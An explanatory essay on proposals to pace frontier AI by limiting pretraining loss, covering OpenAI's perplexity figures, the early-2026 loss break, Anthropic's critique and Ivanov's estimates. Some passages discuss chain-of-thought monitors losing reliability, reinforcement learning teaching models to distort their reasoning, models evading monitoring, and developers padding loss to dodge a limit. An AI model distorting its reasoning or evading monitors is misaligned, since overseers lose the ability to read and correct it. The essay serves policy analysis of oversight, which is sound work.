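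Hooker's objections are much stronger against a ban on training above a compute threshold than against a threshold that only triggers an evaluation. Under a ban at 10^25 FLOP, every gain in efficiency lets developers legally build a more dangerous model. If the threshold only triggers an evaluation, setting it too low wastes some testing, and setting it too high misses some models. Missing models is the serious problem, and it has already happened. DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the European threshold, yet it scored 73% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 85% for GPT-4.5, the best model in Mertens and colleagues' sample. The rule therefore needs the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold.

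### OpenAI's proposal to limit loss

A limit on loss would not loosen as training methods become more efficient, because a developer who needs less compute to reach a given loss also reaches the limit sooner. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that most AI techniques harness intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If so, how well a model predicts text should be a good guide to what developers can build from it.

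To support the proposal, OpenAI published measurements that competitors could learn from. It had tracked perplexity privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). From GPT-3.5 onwards, the test text has been internal OpenAI code that the company keeps out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values:

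| Loss | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | The first groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative capabilities, not yet known |

A model with a loss of 0.99 gives the right next token a probability of about 37% on average (the geometric mean), and one with a loss of 0.76 gives it about 47%. The numbers look close, but KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) notes that Pachocki credits GPT-3.5 with little more than fluent conversation.

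Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). His example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes before it answers for signs of bad intentions.

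Pachocki wrote in the September essay *An Alien Mind* (2026) that OpenAI was becoming less able to rely on monitoring its models' written reasoning, partly because better pretraining makes models much smarter even when they write no reasoning down. A limit on loss would slow this improvement in what models can do without written reasoning. Pachocki also called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce.

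One disadvantage of loss compared with compute is that a developer can't know it exactly in advance. But scaling laws fitted to smaller runs usually predict it well, and a developer can measure loss during training and stop when the model reaches the limit.

### The break in early 2026

OpenAI's figures also started a debate about how fast AI is improving. In an analysis for METR, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. The fitted loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The total fall was about 0.07 in the roughly three years before the break and about 0.12 in the nine months after it.

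A sevenfold steeper fall in loss doesn't mean that methods improved seven times as fast. Using the exponent of 0.05 that Kaplan and colleagues measured in 2020, and assuming loss has no floor, a fall from 0.90 to 0.878 takes about 1.6 times the effective compute, and a fall from 0.90 to 0.744 takes about 45 times. This conversion is rough because the exponent comes from web text and much smaller models. But 1.6-fold annual growth in effective compute is surprisingly low for a period in which AI budgets grew quickly, so the slow years need explaining as much as the fast one.

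One explanation is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years while its research and its supply of chips kept growing. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, calls this the null hypothesis to beat and criticises METR for leaving it out. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a new base model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then have used the accumulated improvements and spare chips for a few larger runs in quick succession. gw estimates that five or six months separate that model from GPT-6.2 Astra. Outsiders think a run of the largest size takes three or four months, so there was enough time for another.

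This account fits the flat stretch well. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar losses although they came out almost three years apart. If OpenAI was catching up, the average over the whole period, about 0.05 a year, is a better guide to the future than either line. This is a little over twice the rate before the break.

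Alternatively, pretraining methods themselves may be improving faster, perhaps because AI systems now help with the research. This would matter far more than a catch-up, which ends once the backlog is gone, because AI-assisted research could keep getting faster. Pachocki thinks a burst of fundamental advances in pretraining is conceivable as soon as 2027.

Part of the pattern could also come from the measurement, as the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small. Ord also objected that recent models train on more code, which would lower their loss on code in particular. OpenAI also changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new one splits the same code into 5% fewer tokens, a loss of 0.904 is equivalent to 0.859 with the old one, and the published figures understate GPT-4o's progress. However, that change came in 2024, so it can't explain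 a break in 2026.

The most useful missing figure is the training compute used to reach each loss. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same chart with training FLOP on the horizontal axis. More compute would explain the break if the 2026 models continued the curve of the older ones, but methods must have improved if they fell well below it. Losses on several kinds of text, measured per character instead of per token, would show how much the code and the tokeniser matter.

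Capability indices, including Epoch's, show no such break, and it is unclear why. METR researchers suggested on 5 December that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Learning to reason at greater length raises a model's index score but does not improve how well it predicts the next token of a fixed text. If these gains were large in 2024 and 2025 and smaller in 2026, an index could rise steadily while loss first stalled and then dropped. METR presents this as a hypothesis, in a note that had less review than its usual reports.

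### Equal loss, unequal capability

Anthropic answered OpenAI on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which included the company's own loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and the lead author of the 2020 paper on scaling laws, called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

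The most basic drawback is that loss doesn't register reinforcement learning, because developers measure it before that stage begins. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives the figures Kaplan used, which set OpenAI's losses beside scores on Anthropic's own capability index:

| Model | Loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

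GPT-4o and o3 differ by 0.002 in loss and 22 points on the index. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A limit that blocked models with a loss below 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also have almost the same loss, but their index scores are 130, 133 and 140.

Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gap between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning. Some of the gap must also come from inference compute, because o1 and o3 reason at length before answering. A loss limit covers neither, while a compute limit covers at least the reinforcement learning, which counts towards the totals in both the European and Californian rules.

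Pachocki acknowledged this gap. The November essay names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list as follows:

- Losses are hard to compare across developers.
- A loss doesn't correspond to any particular test that someone could act on.
- It leaves out advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

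It is hard to choose a loss limit because loss isn't tied to particular tests. Pachocki expects transformative capabilities at a loss between 0.68 and 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, remarked that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. A regulator who set the limit at 0.70 would be guessing, though the 10^25 FLOP limit was also a guess.

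### Keeping the score artificially bad

Under a loss limit, developers would want their models to look worse than they are, whereas on a leaderboard they want them to look better. It is easy to make a model predict badly on purpose. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite, because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero and −ln 0 is infinite.

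A subtler trick would be to mix each prediction with noise. If a model puts 90% of its probability on its real prediction and spreads the other 10% over random tokens, its loss rises by up to −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. That could raise a model's loss from 0.76 to nearly 0.87, but anyone who knew about the noise could remove it.

An auditor who read the training program would probably catch both tricks. Larsen and colleagues worry more about cases where nobody can tell whether a developer is cheating. For example, a company might switch to predicting several tokens at once, change its tokeniser, or add training data that happens to worsen the score in a way that is hard to undo. They think auditors might need to train the model a little further to see whether it suddenly gets better at predicting text. In reply to a similar objection, Davidmanheim said that a pretrained model's loss is still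 harder to manipulate than most alternatives.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies, even when they report it honestly. OpenAI and Anthropic each measure loss on their own private code, so only the slopes of their curves are comparable, not the values, as oaoage notes. Anthropic's tokeniser also splits text into more pieces, each of which is easier to predict. According to Davidmanheim, an unadjusted limit on loss per token would therefore make Anthropic's models look closer to the limit than OpenAI's. OpenAI employees answered that adjusting for this is not hard, and they are right, since dividing the total loss by the number of characters removes the effect.

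The problem of private test sets is harder to solve. Companies test on private code because public text may leak into training and make a model look better than it is. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared test set. The third party would have to keep the text secret from every developer and run the test on their unreleased models, so developers would have to trust it with access to those models.

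### Pushing developers towards reinforcement learning

If a rule limits only pretraining, developers will put more effort into whatever it doesn't limit. The Rupture Brief reports that Kaplan warned they would scale up reinforcement learning instead, and that this "may be a more dangerous path".

In his September essay, Pachocki writes that a model may have well-meaning habits of thought from pretraining, but if later training rewards it heavily for reaching very hard objectives, it can learn to distort those thoughts to suit the goal. He also notes that current algorithms improve easily measured skills faster than those that are hard to score. More reinforcement learning on a fixed base model could therefore produce a system that is very good at reaching its objectives but less reliable in how it does so.

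On the other hand, a loss limit might keep reasoning visible, because a model with weaker pretraining has to do more of its thinking in writing, where monitors can read it. But the limit might also encourage the kind of training most likely to corrupt that reasoning. Neither company has published evidence that settles which effect would be larger.

A limit also doesn't stop research on better pretraining methods. If methods improved threefold a year during a two-year pause, a developer that resumed at its old compute budget could increase its effective compute ninefold at once. Larsen and colleagues call such unused progress an overhang. Someone could also steal the methods and use them without observing the limit. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict pretraining research. They concede that almost every proposal for slowing AI creates some overhang, but argue that the time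 gained can still be worth the faster progress that follows.

### How much a loss limit would slow progress

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, tried to measure how much improvement a loss limit would leave untouched. The sample was 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. Ivanov measured how well each one's base model predicted text written after all of the models' training data, adjusted for differences between tokenisers, and fitted a straight-line formula:

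ECI = a + b × loss + c × release date

ECI is the score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and a, b and c are fitted constants. The constant c is how fast scores rise when loss stays the same, estimated at 6.9 points a year (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year over the same period, so models with a fixed loss improved 52% as fast (35–75%). If the result carries over to frontier developers, a loss limit would at most halve the pace of progress.

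The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores, and the result hardly changed when Ivanov measured loss on web pages or miscellaneous text instead of code. This weakens Ord's objection to OpenAI's use of code, at least for open-weight models.

The 52% is much less certain to hold under a real limit. Ivanov warns that it may not transfer to closed models, especially once post-training and inference compute are the only ways left to improve. Companies would move staff and chips into those areas, which could raise the figure. But developers of open-weight models can train on the outputs of stronger closed models, so some of the 6.9 points may come indirectly from those models' better pretraining. A limit on every developer would remove that source.

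OpenAI's history suggests that scores can rise much faster than 6.9 points a year for a while, even when loss barely changes. GPT-4o and o3 came out 11 months apart with almost the same loss, and o3 scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's index. That is well above 6.9 points a year, even if the two indices differ somewhat in scale. Ivanov's sample contains only reasoning models, so it leaves out the one-off jump that came with reasoning. A loss limit would not have prevented that jump, and it would not prevent a similar one in the future.

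Larsen and colleagues think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They still support the proposal because a flawed standard that companies follow can improve over time. But they want a reasonable third party to judge compliance, and Pachocki's essay doesn't name one. Kaplan favours a set of measures that also covers overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, with outside evaluators working inside the companies.
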